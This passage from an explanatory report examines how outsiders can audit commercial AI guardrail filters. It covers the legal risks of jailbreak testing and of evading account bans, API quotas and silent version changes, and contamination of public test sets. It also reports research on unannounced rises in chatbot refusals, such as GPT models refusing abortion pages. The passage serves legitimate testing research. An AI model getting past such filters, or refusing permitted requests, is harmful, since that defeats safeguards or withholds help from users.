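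*Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) involved something closer to an audit. To find out whether job websites' algorithms discriminated, researchers wanted to create fictitious profiles, which the sites' terms forbade. A federal judge in Washington, D.C., concluded that breaking a website's terms of service was not a crime under the Act, so the researchers faced no threat of prosecution, and dismissed the case for that reason. Other courts don't have to follow the decision because it came from a trial court.

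A tester faces more legal risk once the vendor has told them to stop using its product. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company broke the Act when it kept using Facebook's computers after Facebook ordered it in a letter to stop. The court also said that violating a website's terms of use doesn't by itself break the Act. So if a vendor closes a researcher's account, opening a second one carries more legal risk than running the test that led to the ban.

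Under the Justice Department's May 2022 charging policy, federal prosecutors should not bring charges over good-faith security research, which the policy defines as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm. They also should not charge someone merely for breaking a website's terms, such as by creating fictional accounts on hiring or housing sites.

Trying to get a prompt injection past a filter fits the definition of security research well. Counting the hate speech that the filter misses fits less well, and testing whether it wrongly blocks questions about breast scans hardly fits at all. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argued in *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* that AI research done for purposes other than security still lacks a clear safe harbor, and that the Justice Department had confirmed this gap. The gap is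 probably harmless for most tests of over-blocking, because they need only a valid account and ordinary messages. At worst, the tester breaks the vendor's terms, which the other half of the policy covers.

The policy is only an instruction to federal prosecutors. The department can withdraw it, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a vendor from suing.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offense to access a program or data knowing the access is unauthorized, and has no defense for public-interest research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a defense for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities. If Parliament writes the defense in terms of vulnerabilities, it will have the same difficulty covering tests for over-blocking as the American policy. A tester with a valid account and no ban is unlikely to need the defense.

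### Is a filter a lock?

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law, forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Software is a copyrighted work, and the ban can apply even if the person does nothing else wrong. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the head of the Copyright Office, may grant temporary exemptions. One exemption already covers good-faith security research.

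In the round that ended in 2024, a petitioner named Weiss asked for an exemption from section 1201 for research into bias in generative AI models. Supporters wanted it to cover other harmful outputs as well. They worried that the security exemption might not protect someone who, for example, manipulated an AI system into discriminating by race. In *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the head of the U.S. Copyright Office recommended refusal, and the Library of Congress (2024) adopted final rules based on that advice in October. The office's reason was that the research probably didn't break section 1201, which is fairly good news for testers.

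Under the statute, a measure counts as an access control if people normally have to supply information, or apply a process or treatment, to get in, so a password qualifies. The office reviewed the three obstacles that researchers had described.

The Copyright Office noted that most federal trial courts don't treat using valid login details as circumvention, even when the user has no permission. The researchers had described opening new accounts after a ban or borrowing a colleague's. The office found that section 1201 covers neither practice, though it added that it wasn't approving of them. That finding wouldn't extend to breaking into an account system, and whether the anti-hacking law applies is a separate question.

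The office reasoned that rate limits, which cap how many messages a user can send in a given time, only require the user to wait, not to supply anything. Software that slows down when it hits the limit is complying with it, and OpenAI's documentation explained how to write such software. The office was more tentative about researchers who switch between internet addresses to avoid a limit. It thought this didn't appear to be circumvention either, but it called the record thin.

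The office also considered guardrails, including "external filters", which include most guardrail products. It concluded that they don't control access in the sense the law requires, because an almost unlimited variety of messages will get through them. They also fail in ordinary use. The office cited research in which OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content without anyone attacking them.

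Even if a filter were an access control, the office doubted that a jailbreak prompt, a message written to get a forbidden answer, would circumvent it. The system processes such a message like any other. The office thought that even the hardest example, a string of seemingly random text added to a request to get past a model's training, might be no different from clever wording. So an adversarial test that only sends messages is unlikely to violate section 1201. This is an agency's reading of the statute, and a court could disagree.

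The Copyright Office's refusal also rested on its view of what was stopping researchers. The Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Letter Class 4 HPC and Joint Academic Researchers* (2024) cited the many people who had signed an open letter as a sign that unclear legal protection was discouraging research. Opponents from the entertainment industry replied that the real obstacle was the AI companies' terms of use, which the office has no power to override. The office largely agreed. In one study it examined, Baidu suspended accounts after repeated jailbreak attempts on its chatbot, and the researchers ran a smaller experiment on it than on the other chatbots. The study showed that account bans hinder research, but the researchers hadn't said they would have evaded the ban if section 1201 had allowed it.

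Anyone who takes a self-hosted filter apart takes a greater legal risk. If the vendor encrypts the model file, a tester who breaks the encryption to look for traces of a public test set is probably circumventing an access control. The security exemption may help if the tester is looking for a security flaw. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy thinks section 1201 probably still forbids breaking encryption for other kinds of AI research.

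The next set of exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The U.S. Copyright Office intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* includes the exemption for good-faith security research. The office has sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions, along with the disputed medical one, into ten classes. Petitions closed in August 2026, so an exemption for AI research would now have to fit into one of those classes. Supporters must submit evidence by December 7, 2026, opponents by February 22, 2027, and replies are due on March 22.

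After the 2024 refusal, the most useful evidence would be a project that someone abandoned because of section 1201 itself. An abandoned audit of a self-hosted filter with an encrypted model would be a much better example than another suspended account.

### European rights to test software

EU law goes further than US law in overriding contracts, at least for software that the customer runs. Under Article 5(3) of the EU Software Directive (2009), a person with the right to use a copy of a program may observe, study or test how it works to determine the ideas behind it. The person must do this while running, loading or storing the program as the license allows. Article 8 voids any contract term that contradicts this right.

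The EU's Court of Justice applied the rule in *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012). World Programming had bought a cheap edition of SAS's statistics software and studied its behavior to write a competing program. The court held that a licensee may study a program in this way even if the license limits what the software may be used for, as long as the licensee doesn't infringe the owner's copyright.

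This seems to conflict directly with Check Point's ban on working out the ideas behind its technology. A hospital in the EU that runs Check Point's filter on its own servers and studies it by sending it messages has a strong argument that the ban is void for that work.

The right has two limits that matter for audits. First, it protects testing meant to discover how a program works, and a vendor could argue that measuring recall only shows how well it performs. A tester can reply that studying a filter's behavior requires recording what it flags. Second, and more seriously, the article doesn't mention publication, so a European customer might be free to test Prisma AIRS on its own equipment but still be bound by the ban on disclosing the results.

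It's doubtful that the right applies to hosted filters. Article 5(3) protects someone who has the right to use "a copy", and a customer who sends messages to a vendor's server never receives one. The customer could argue that the program runs at its request and that it pays for the right to run it. The vendor could cite *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015). In that case, the Court of Justice held that the user rights in the EU's Database Directive don't apply to a database the directive doesn't protect, so the owner can restrict users by contract. By the same logic, a customer who doesn't need a copyright license to use a hosted filter gets none of the rights that limit such a license. The vendor's argument seems to fit the wording better, but it means that moving a program to a server can remove a right that Article 8 was meant to secure.

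### Trade secrets

Vendors can also argue that a test exposes trade secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue someone who acquires or reveals a secret through "improper means", such as theft or breaking a duty of secrecy. The Act's definition of that term excludes reverse engineering.

CrowdStrike made this argument against NSS. The Delaware judge had no doubt that Falcon's methods of detecting threats were trade secrets, but found none in the report. NSS had tested Falcon as a black box and described how well it performed against different kinds of threat, without revealing how it detected them. An audit that reports a filter's recall and false positive rate is in much the same position. A report that listed the exact phrases a filter looks for would be more likely to violate trade secret law, especially if the tester had learned them from documents that the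 vendor supplied in confidence. This is another reason for a tester to be wary of privileged access.

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive (2016) allows people to learn a secret by observing, studying or testing a product that is on public sale or lawfully in their possession, unless they have a valid contractual duty not to acquire the secret. A contractual ban on studying a program isn't a valid duty if the Software Directive makes it void. But if that directive doesn't cover hosted services, the ban may stand for them, and breaking it may lead to a trade secret claim as well as a contract claim.

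The Trade Secrets Directive also protects people who reveal misconduct or illegal activity in the public interest. A guardrail's low recall isn't misconduct in itself, but it might help prove misconduct if the vendor had knowingly advertised a much higher figure.

### Test material that is illegal to hold

Contracts and copyright matter much less when the test messages are illegal. Many buyers want their filter to catch images of child sexual abuse, and the ordinary way to measure recall would be to collect a few hundred such images and count how many the filter flags. In the United States, knowingly possessing or distributing them is a serious federal crime, and the law has no general exception for research. A narrow defense covers someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police, but two images are too few to measure recall usefully.

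Uploading the images to a hosted filter could count as a separate offense. US law also requires online providers to report apparent abuse material they discover, so the upload could lead to a report about the tester. Using artificial images doesn't remove these risks, because the federal definition includes computer-generated images that look like photographs of real children.

Testing only the text side of a filter is much safer, because the offenses mainly concern images, not written requests for them. If an image generator sits behind the filter, a request that gets through may produce an illegal image, in which case the tester has committed a crime by finding the flaw. Sending requests to the filter alone removes that risk, though obscenity laws can still apply to some written material.

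To test image filters, a tester could use legal substitutes such as adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children. A filter that recognizes both may still miss child sexual abuse images, so good scores would be only indirect evidence that it works.

British law is similar. Under the Protection of Children Act 1978, it's a crime to make an indecent photograph of a child, and the courts treat downloading one as making it. The Act also covers realistic computer-generated images. Having a legitimate reason is a defense to possessing an image, but not to making one.

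In November 2025 the British government proposed a way around this for AI testing. An amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill would let ministers designate AI developers and child protection organizations as authorized testers, who could then check, without committing an offense, whether a model can produce abuse images. The plan targeted image-generating models, and a university lab that wants to measure a commercial filter isn't an obvious candidate for designation. The ordinary offenses still apply to anyone ministers haven't designated, though the lab could perhaps ask a designated organization to run the test.

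US proposals have been narrower. The PROACTIV AI Data Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would give some legal protection to developers that screen their training data for abuse images, which is different from testing a filter. In its request to the Copyright Office, the Hacking Policy Council gave the production of synthetic abuse material as an example of what researchers should be able to test. But an exemption from section 1201 would have lifted only the copyright ban, and the law against the images would still have applied.

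### Contract, civil and criminal risk

The table gives the likely legal position in the United States and any important differences in the EU and UK. "Other civil liability" means a lawsuit that doesn't depend on the contract alone.

| What the tester does | Breach of contract? | Other civil liability? | Criminal liability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends ordinary test messages from a valid account | Depends on the vendor's terms | Unlikely | Unlikely |
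| Publishes recall and false positive rates despite a ban | Yes, unless the customer is an individual whom the Consumer Review Fairness Act protects | Trade secret claim is weak for a black-box test; defamation claim possible if the result is false | No |
| Tests through a customer's account against the vendor's terms | Yes, by the customer | Interference claim possible if the tester knew the terms | Unlikely after *Van Buren*, though the court left the role of contracts open |
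| Opens a new account after a ban | Usually | Anti-hacking claim possible; section 1201 claim unlikely | Possible under US and UK anti-hacking laws |
| Sends jailbreak prompts to get past the filter | Depends on the vendor's terms | Section 1201 claim unlikely | Unlikely from a valid account |
| Works out how a self-hosted filter behaves by sending it messages | Often, but the EU Software Directive may void the ban | Trade secret claim possible if the tester owes a duty of secrecy | Unlikely |
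| Breaks the encryption on a self-hosted filter | Usually | Section 1201 claim likely, unless the security exemption applies | Under section 1201, only if willful and for financial gain |
| Holds, uploads or generates images of child sexual abuse | Yes | Possible, including claims by victims | Yes, with no general defense for research |

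## How do API limits and silent product changes restrict a test?

Suppose the hospital's vendor has agreed to everything, so the university lab may test the filter and publish the results. The lab sends 400 harmless patient messages, and the filter flags none of them. The lab still can't report a false positive rate of zero. If the true rate is *q*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 400 messages is (1 − *q*)^400, and that chance stays above 5% until *q* reaches about 0.75%. At 95% confidence, then, the filter might still block one harmless message in every 130 or so. On a chatbot that gets 10,000 harmless messages a day, that would be about 75 patients turned away daily. (A handy shortcut is to divide three by the number of messages.)

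Measuring a low rate precisely takes far more messages. For a margin of error *m* at 95% confidence, the number needed is roughly

*n* = 1.96² × *q*(1 − *q*) / *m*²

If the true rate is near 0.5% and the lab wants to estimate it to within 0.1 percentage points, *n* is about 19,100. A lab allowed 10,000 calls a month would need two months. Halving the margin of error would quadruple the number of messages, and measuring separate rates for English and Spanish speakers would take about 19,100 messages in each language.

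If those messages come from a source that contains almost nothing harmful, the lab needs to read only the hundred or so that the filter flags and set aside any it was right to flag. Measuring a recall of about 80% to within three points takes only about 680 harmful messages, but somebody has to write or find every one.

### Quotas and length limits

A paying customer can usually send enough messages for a test. Google Cloud allows each project 1,200 Model Armor queries a minute by default, so 19,100 messages would take 16 minutes. AWS's *Quotas*, in its European Sovereign Cloud documentation, lists a limit of 1,500 requests a minute for the newest way of calling Bedrock's filter, although AWS may slow down sudden bursts. Even an adversarial test with 10,000 rewrites of each of 200 harmful messages would take 28 hours at Google's rate.

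Free accounts have much lower limits. Microsoft gives free users of Azure AI Content Safety 5,000 text records a month, and a record holds up to 1,000 characters. At that rate, 19,100 short messages would take almost four months. A message of 7,500 characters would use eight records, so a tester could send only 625 a month. The quota therefore mostly affects testers without a budget, and it gives the vendor more time to change the product before they finish.

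Length limits can distort a result even when a tester can make plenty of calls. Model Armor screens up to 65,536 tokens of text (about 262,000 characters) for prompt injection and harmful content. If a longer text triggers no match, the filter returns "EXECUTION_SKIPPED" instead of "NO_MATCH_FOUND". A tester can count those texts as misses, which is right for an application that lets unscreened text through. If the tester leaves them out, the recall covers only texts within the limit and any longer ones the filter caught. Either choice is reasonable, but readers need to know which was made.

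The limit has also changed a lot. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, all the product's filters supported up to 2,000 tokens in May 2025. The prompt injection filter's limit rose to 10,000 in July 2025, and the present limit took effect in August 2026. A test that hid attacks in 5,000-token documents would have exceeded the limit in June 2025 but not in August 2025. Google's real-time streaming mode has no token limit, so the same document may be treated differently depending on how the customer's software sends it.

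### Low, medium or high

If a filter returns a continuous score for each message, a tester can try every threshold after a single run. The tester sorts the messages by score, lowers the threshold one message at a time, and calculates recall and the false positive rate at each step. Plotting these pairs shows how much the false positive rate rises with each gain in recall.

Most large vendors return much coarser output. The table gives the number of thresholds one run can compare, excluding the trivial one that flags everything.

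| Filter | What the tester gets back | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock Guardrails, older API | Overall verdict: intervened or none | 1 |
| Bedrock Guardrails, newer API | Severity of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0 | 5 |
| Model Armor | No match, or low, medium or high confidence | 3 |
| Azure AI Content Safety, text | Severity from 0 to 7, or 0, 2, 4 or 6 | 7 or 3 |
| Microsoft Foundry's built-in filter | Safe, low, medium or high severity | 3 |
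| OpenAI's moderation API | Score between 0 and 1 | Practically unlimited |

Suppose filter A flags 60% of harmful messages and 0.2% of harmless ones at its "High" setting, and 78% and 0.9% at "Medium and above". A rival, filter B, flags 70% and 0.5%. To compare the two fairly, the tester would want A's recall at B's false positive rate of 0.5%. Recall can't fall as the threshold loosens, so A's recall at that rate would be between 60% and 78%. Filter B could be anywhere from ten points better than A to eight points worse, and sending more messages wouldn't narrow that range.

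The coarse verdicts matter less to a hospital that has already bought filter A, because the vendor offers customers the same few thresholds and the hospital couldn't use the points in between. They mainly make it harder to compare products. They also hide gradual changes, because a message whose score falls from 0.9 to 0.6 may keep the same label.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) introduced a newer API in June with "numeric severity and confidence scores". According to AWS's *Score definitions*, the severity scores come in the six steps listed above and measure how strongly a message matches a category of harm, not the classifier's confidence. A tester therefore can't assume that a severity of 0.6 corresponds to any of Bedrock's older strength settings. The older API's overall verdict, as the consultancy Classmethod describes it,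 is only whether the guardrail intervened, so a tester who relies on it has to repeat the whole run for each setting.

### The settings customers choose

Outsiders can't see which settings customers use. The default is an obvious choice for a test. Microsoft sets it at medium severity for text from models that customers deploy through its serverless service. But vendors encourage customers to change the defaults. Google Cloud suggests starting with "High" for hate speech and harassment and "Medium" for prompt injection, with separate configurations for prompts and responses.

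A lab can cover many of these choices in one run. Model Armor has four adjustable categories of harmful content, and a customer can turn each one off or set it to one of three thresholds, which gives 256 combinations. Google Cloud includes a confidence level for each category in the filter's response. A tester who sets all four categories to the lowest threshold can therefore work out what any of the 256 combinations would have flagged.

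A test of the standard filter may not show how it behaves for customers who write their own rules. Since September 2026, Google has offered a preview feature that lets customers list words and patterns to reduce false alarms. If a hospital has added "breast scan" to its list, a lab that tests the standard filter could report a false alarm that the hospital has already fixed.

### Which version did the lab test?

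Between March 2025 and March 2026, Google announced six upgrades to Model Armor's detection filters in its release notes without giving any of them a version number. Some applied only in certain regions, so two labs testing on the same day could have been testing different filters. The notes also give little detail about how much the filters changed. One upgrade was described as bringing "increased efficacy and higher model quality scores", which is too vague to show whether a recall figure from the previous month still held.

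The filter can give different results even when its classifier stays the same. Until February 2026, Model Armor skipped a message if the tester labelled it as Spanish but Model Armor detected Portuguese. Now it accepts the tester's label.

Google began letting customers choose a numbered filter version in May 2026. Google Cloud's *Set the filter version* recommends fixing the number to "prevent changes in threat detection logic". This helps testers, but Google has changed versions without changing their numbers. Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* shows that v3, released in May, got an upgraded filter for hate speech and other harmful content in July, and that v4 got updated prompt injection detection in November. Both versions were new and labeled "Latest" at the time, so Google may stop changing a version once it becomes "Stable". Until that is clear, a tester should record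 the date as well as the number.

The version labeled "stable" also depends on the region. It has been v3 in most regions since September, but it was still v1 in Seoul when Google announced the change. Elsewhere, Google plans to retire v1 and v2 on December 17, 2026. After that date, testers in most regions won't be able to rerun tests to check published results for those versions.

Amazon, by contrast, has moved away from version numbers. Requests to the older Bedrock API name a guardrail version, as AWS's *BedrockRuntime / Client / apply_guardrail* shows, but that number belongs to the guardrail the customer set up and may not change when Amazon updates the underlying classifier. The newer API has "no versions to manage", according to the announcement. Developers may well like that, but testers can report only the date of a test.

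Testers can more easily keep the version fixed when they run the software themselves. Lakera's *Container version* (2026) describes release 2.0.474 of its packaged filter, which includes a retrained prompt injection model and a content moderation update based on customer feedback. A lab that keeps a copy of that release can repeat its test on the same filter, if its license lets it keep running old releases.

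A lab can at least check whether a hosted filter has changed by saving a set of messages with their verdicts, resending the messages later and comparing the results. If the set has 300 messages and every verdict matches, the shortcut from the start of this section gives an upper limit of about 1% on the share of similar messages whose verdicts have changed. If several verdicts differ, the lab should resend those messages a few times before attributing the differences to an update, in case the filter is inconsistent.

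### AI Watchman

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest public exercise of this kind, a system called AI Watchman that tracked OpenAI's moderation API and several language models. The researchers took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, and added 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on these 421 topics and fixed the revision of each page so that later edits couldn't affect the results.

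The system sent the pages to OpenAI's moderation API every week. Every two weeks, it also asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to repeat the text, and counted the refusals. The moderation API flagged 2.4% of the pages, mostly for violence. One flagged page was biographical and described the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter.

Dai and colleagues confirmed one change that OpenAI had announced, a drop in refusals with GPT-5. GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the pages, compared with 3.9% for GPT-4.1. The gap could have more to do with long texts than with sensitive subjects. Text length was the stated reason for about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals and 5% of GPT-5's, and without those refusals, both models refused a little over 1% of the pages. Dai and colleagues point out, however, that the stated reasons may not be the real ones.

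Dai and colleagues also found changes that OpenAI hadn't announced. In late August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's rate for abortion rose from zero to 20%, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits over mailed abortion pills. They treat a connection with the bill as speculation. The numbers are also small, as the 20% was two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion".

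GPT-4.1's refusals on abortion rose to 30% soon afterwards, and the researchers checked that increase by repeating some requests 100 times. The model explicitly refused to repeat "Abortion" 88 times and avoided doing so the other 12. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, though it had not refused that page in earlier rounds. If it had always refused the page three times in four, the chance of even two earlier rounds without a refusal would have been only about 6%. This supports the researchers' conclusion that the model probably changed. A single run could easily have missed the change, since one try in four would have shown no refusal.

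This is only indirect evidence about guardrail products, because these unannounced changes were in language models. Dai and colleagues describe the moderation API as constant between public updates, yet they list 92 pages, about 3% of the total, on which its results differed between collection dates. Their records include results from an older version of the API, which they dated to July 2024 by matching its verdicts to those saved from an earlier study. If the count of 92 includes those results, it reflects a known change of model rather than an unannounced one.

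Filters are easier to monitor than chatbots because their verdicts come in a fixed format. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.1, Dai and colleagues had to write an almost entirely new list of refusal phrases. Filters can also cost less to monitor. OpenAI's moderation API is free, but they estimated that running the three language models weekly for a year would cost between $11,180 and $14,300. Repeating each request often enough to measure random variation could multiply that by a hundred.

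### The end of Perspective API

A vendor can also withdraw a filter. Since 2017, Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has offered Perspective API, a free service that scores text for "toxicity", meaning rude or disrespectful language likely to drive people out of a discussion. News sites used it to moderate comments, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw is closing it on December 31, 2026.

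Researchers came to depend heavily on Perspective. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) lists 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for judging other toxicity detectors, and 18 were critiques. The other 140 used its scores as a measuring tool: 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion and 29 to filter training data. An error in Perspective could therefore affect findings about other subjects.

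Replication was already difficult while the service was running, because Jigsaw retrained the model without giving users a version number or a way to stay on the old version. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Luiza Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used test set, with a later version of the API. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by almost half. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a public toxicity benchmark, although the models' answers had not changed.

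Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation. A researcher who submitted long forum posts would have received a score for each one and had no obvious reason to suspect that most of the text hadn't been scored.

Before the shutdown, Hartmann and colleagues scored 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets and published the scores. Other researchers can use the scores to recheck an analysis of those texts or try a different threshold, but nobody will be able to repeat a Perspective study on new text after December. The archive also doesn't show what an earlier model would have returned, so a surprising result from 2021 may stay unexplained. The scoring ran from late May to late August 2026, and without a version number the researchers could only attach the time of each request. If Jigsaw retrained the model during those three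 months, the archive contains scores from two versions of it.

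## Why does undisclosed training data make test results hard to interpret?

The easiest test messages to get are those that other researchers have already published and labelled. Filter developers train their products on the same public collections, so a tester who can't see a product's training data can't tell which test messages the filter has learned from.

Suppose a filter gives the right verdict on 95% of a public set of 1,000 messages, 600 of which were in its training data. It makes 50 mistakes in total. If it gets 99% of the 600 right, 6 of those mistakes are on messages it was trained on and the other 44 are on the 400 new ones. Its accuracy on new messages is therefore 89%, so a buyer who expected one wrong verdict in 20 would get about one in nine.

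If *A* is the overall accuracy, *s* the share of the set that was in the training data and *a* the accuracy on that share, the accuracy on the remaining messages is

*u* = (*A* − *sa*) / (1 − *s*)

An outside tester knows only a guardrail's overall score on a test set, not how much of that set was in its training data. If the overall score is 95% and the guardrail scores 99% on the examples it was trained on, its score on new examples would be 94% if a fifth of the test set had been in the training data, and 79% if four-fifths had.

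### How much overlap have developers found?

Developers can measure contamination because they hold the training data. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, compared six public test sets with the data used to train their own Polish filter. They found that 899 of the 900 messages in one set, PL-Guard, were in the training data because they had loaded the test set as training material. The filter wrongly flagged 1% of PL-Guard's safe messages, compared with 5.5% of safe messages from another source. The developers discarded the PL-Guard scores.

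Overlap doesn't always inflate a score, though. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, audited a filter for Russian and English. About 21% of the prompts in one English test set, Aegis 2.0, overlapped with the filter's training data, even after a cleaning step meant to prevent this. When they removed the 199 exact matches, the filter's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed at 0.823, so *a* in the formula was no higher than *u*. The filter had trained on 464,092 items and may not have memorized the matches.

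Text matching also misses some overlap between test and training data. Oblakov and colleagues found that at least 27% of the prompt injections in a Russian test set overlapped with the training data. An English set made from the same attacks showed almost no overlap, because the search compared texts only within one language.

Outsiders can't repeat either kind of audit on a product whose training data is secret. Górski and colleagues compared their filter with several others but could check only their own training data. Even a vendor may not know everything its filter was trained on, since many filters start as general language models that another company trained. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reported that test sets had entered the training data of such models. Its evidence concerns tests of general ability, but safety tests could also have entered the training data of a model that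 a filter is built on.

### New messages from a familiar source

Developers often train a filter on one part of a public dataset and test it on the rest. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper on Roblox's filter, describes this practice. Splitting the data this way keeps identical messages out of the test, but the two parts still share an author, a format and a style.

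*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. When training and test messages came from the same datasets, one classifier had an AUC of 0.996. (AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a random malicious prompt a higher score than a random harmless one.) When Fomin trained it on all but one dataset and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset, the AUC fell to 0.912. Across four language models, the gap ranged from 8 to 16.5 points.

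The likely reason is that many of these datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a classifier can do well by learning, for example, that anything formatted like an email from the Enron collection is harmless. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time.

Fomin, who works for a security vendor, didn't measure this gap in commercial filters, where it could be larger or smaller. But the finding means even the 89% in the worked example may be too high, because the 400 new messages came from the same collection as the other 600.

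### Whose definition of harm?

A user might write, "A man on the bus called my sister a ___. How do I report him?", with a racial slur in place of the blank. A tester would probably label the message harmless and count a flag as a false positive. But the vendor may have told its labellers to mark every message that contains a slur, in which case the filter did what the vendor intended.

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives Meta's original rules for its filter. The category for violence and hate includes statements that "contain slurs". Another rule, which would be very hard to guess, is that if someone expresses an intent to hurt themselves, a reply that doesn't link to health resources is inappropriate, "even if entirely supportive". Because Meta published these rules, a reader can tell a mistake from a policy and judge whether the policy is sensible. If a vendor keeps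 its rules secret, a tester can still report that the filter blocks people who quote slurs, but can't say whether the vendor would regard that as a fault.

Differences in how datasets define "harmless" can affect a score more than any other factor. At the same setting, Górski and colleagues' filter had false positive rates of 10% on one public test set and 86% on another. The second set labeled posts harmless if moderators on a Polish social network had left them up, and many of those posts were full of profanity and insults. But the difference in definition doesn't fully explain the result, because a rival filter flagged only 23% of the same posts and had a higher F1 score.

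The same problem affects recall. *GUARDSET-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 filters on messages generated from more than 150 published policies. On the finance messages, Microsoft's Azure filter had a recall of 0% and Amazon's Bedrock filter 53%. Azure's standard categories are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, so there is no obvious reason it would flag insider trading. The result is useful to a bank that needs to filter such messages, but it is little evidence of how well Azure's filter catches hate speech.

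A tester can reduce the mismatch by using only categories that the product claims to cover. Some filters also accept written definitions of categories. Inan and colleagues gave Llama Guard each public test set's categories before testing it, which is fairer than judging it by rules it had not been given.

### Guessing where the gaps are

A filter marketed as covering 20 languages and ten categories of harm has 200 combinations to test. Each recall figure needs about 680 harmful messages, so a full test would need about 136,000, and more to cover dialects. Labs are unlikely to write that many, so they have to choose which combinations to test.

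Details about the training data make it easier to choose what to test. Inan and colleagues' labelled data had 3,915 prompts about planning crimes but only 89 about suicide and self-harm, and they set aside a quarter of the data for testing. Self-harm would be a good category to test first because the model had so few examples to learn from.

*Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy et al., 2024) includes a table of the 18 people who labelled data for IBM's filter. All of them lived in the United States, and the table lists none as Asian, so a tester might start with insults aimed at Asian people, or with British slang that Americans could misread.

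However, a gap in the training data only suggests where a guardrail might fail. IBM says it trained Granite Guardian only on English. Yet IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reported that the filter led the rankings on GuardBench, a collection of 40 datasets that includes tests in French, German, Italian and Spanish. The general language model it was built on had probably learned enough of those languages to help.

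### What developers disclose

The first papers on Llama Guard and Granite Guardian answer many of a tester's questions.

| | Llama Guard (2023) | Granite Guardian (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of human-written prompts | Anthropic's public harmlessness data | Anthropic's public harmlessness data |
| Amount labelled by people | 13,997 prompts and responses | About 10,000 prompt-response pairs |
| Labellers | Meta's in-house red team | 18 people in the US, three per pair |
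| Labelling rules | Category definitions | Full guidelines with examples |
| Machine-written text | Responses | Prompts and responses |

Oblakov and colleagues also trained on part of Anthropic's collection, so a test built from it would probably overstate the performance of all three filters. An outsider can work that out only because the developers named their source. NVIDIA also named the dataset used to train its filter, *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3*, and Oblakov and colleagues warned that this data overlaps with the test portion of Aegis 2.0. A buyer can therefore give less weight to the filter's score on that test.

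IBM's disclosure also shows how much labellers disagree even when they have written guidelines. Padhi and colleagues reported agreement scores from 0.89 for unethical prompts down to 0.67 for responses involving jailbreaks. A filter could lose points on the jailbreak responses just by matching the minority of labellers.

Descriptions of later versions can be much vaguer. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* says that Meta added "human and synthetically generated data" to cover new categories and languages. IBM describes the data for Granite Guardian 4.1 as human annotations and synthetic data from internal red-teaming. Neither description is detailed enough to check a test set for overlap with the training data.

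OpenAI was fairly open about its early moderation model. In a 2022 paper, Todor Markov and colleagues explained the model's categories and how OpenAI selected messages from its own traffic for labelling. They released a test set of 1,680 labelled prompts, which Inan and colleagues and Oblakov and colleagues later used. OpenAI has since replaced the model, so the paper is mainly of historical interest. OpenAI's current documentation explains how to read the flags and scores but doesn't help a tester look for contamination. The test set has been public for four years, so any newer filter could have trained on it.

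Release notes for closed products contain little useful information for testers, and Google's give no information about the data used for its filter upgrades. Some vendors, such as Lakera, update their filters using customer feedback, so once a tester reports a wrong verdict to one of them, the message may no longer be safe to reuse in a test.

### Held-out test sets

A held-out test set prevents direct contamination as long as it stays secret. Oblakov and colleagues set aside 156 Russian dialogues before developing their filter and used them once, after finishing it. The filter wrongly flagged 40 of the 71 safe replies, or 56%. The rates were 4% and 19% on two test sets that had guided development. The held-out replies were all role-play answers to jailbreak attempts, an unusual kind of text, so the gap doesn't measure how inflated the other scores were, but it did expose a weakness that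 the regular tests had missed.

Keeping a test secret doesn't help if the tester adapts its messages from public material that the vendor also trained on. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) treats such a test as contaminated from the start. Rewriting famous jailbreak posts and keeping the new versions private would therefore achieve little.

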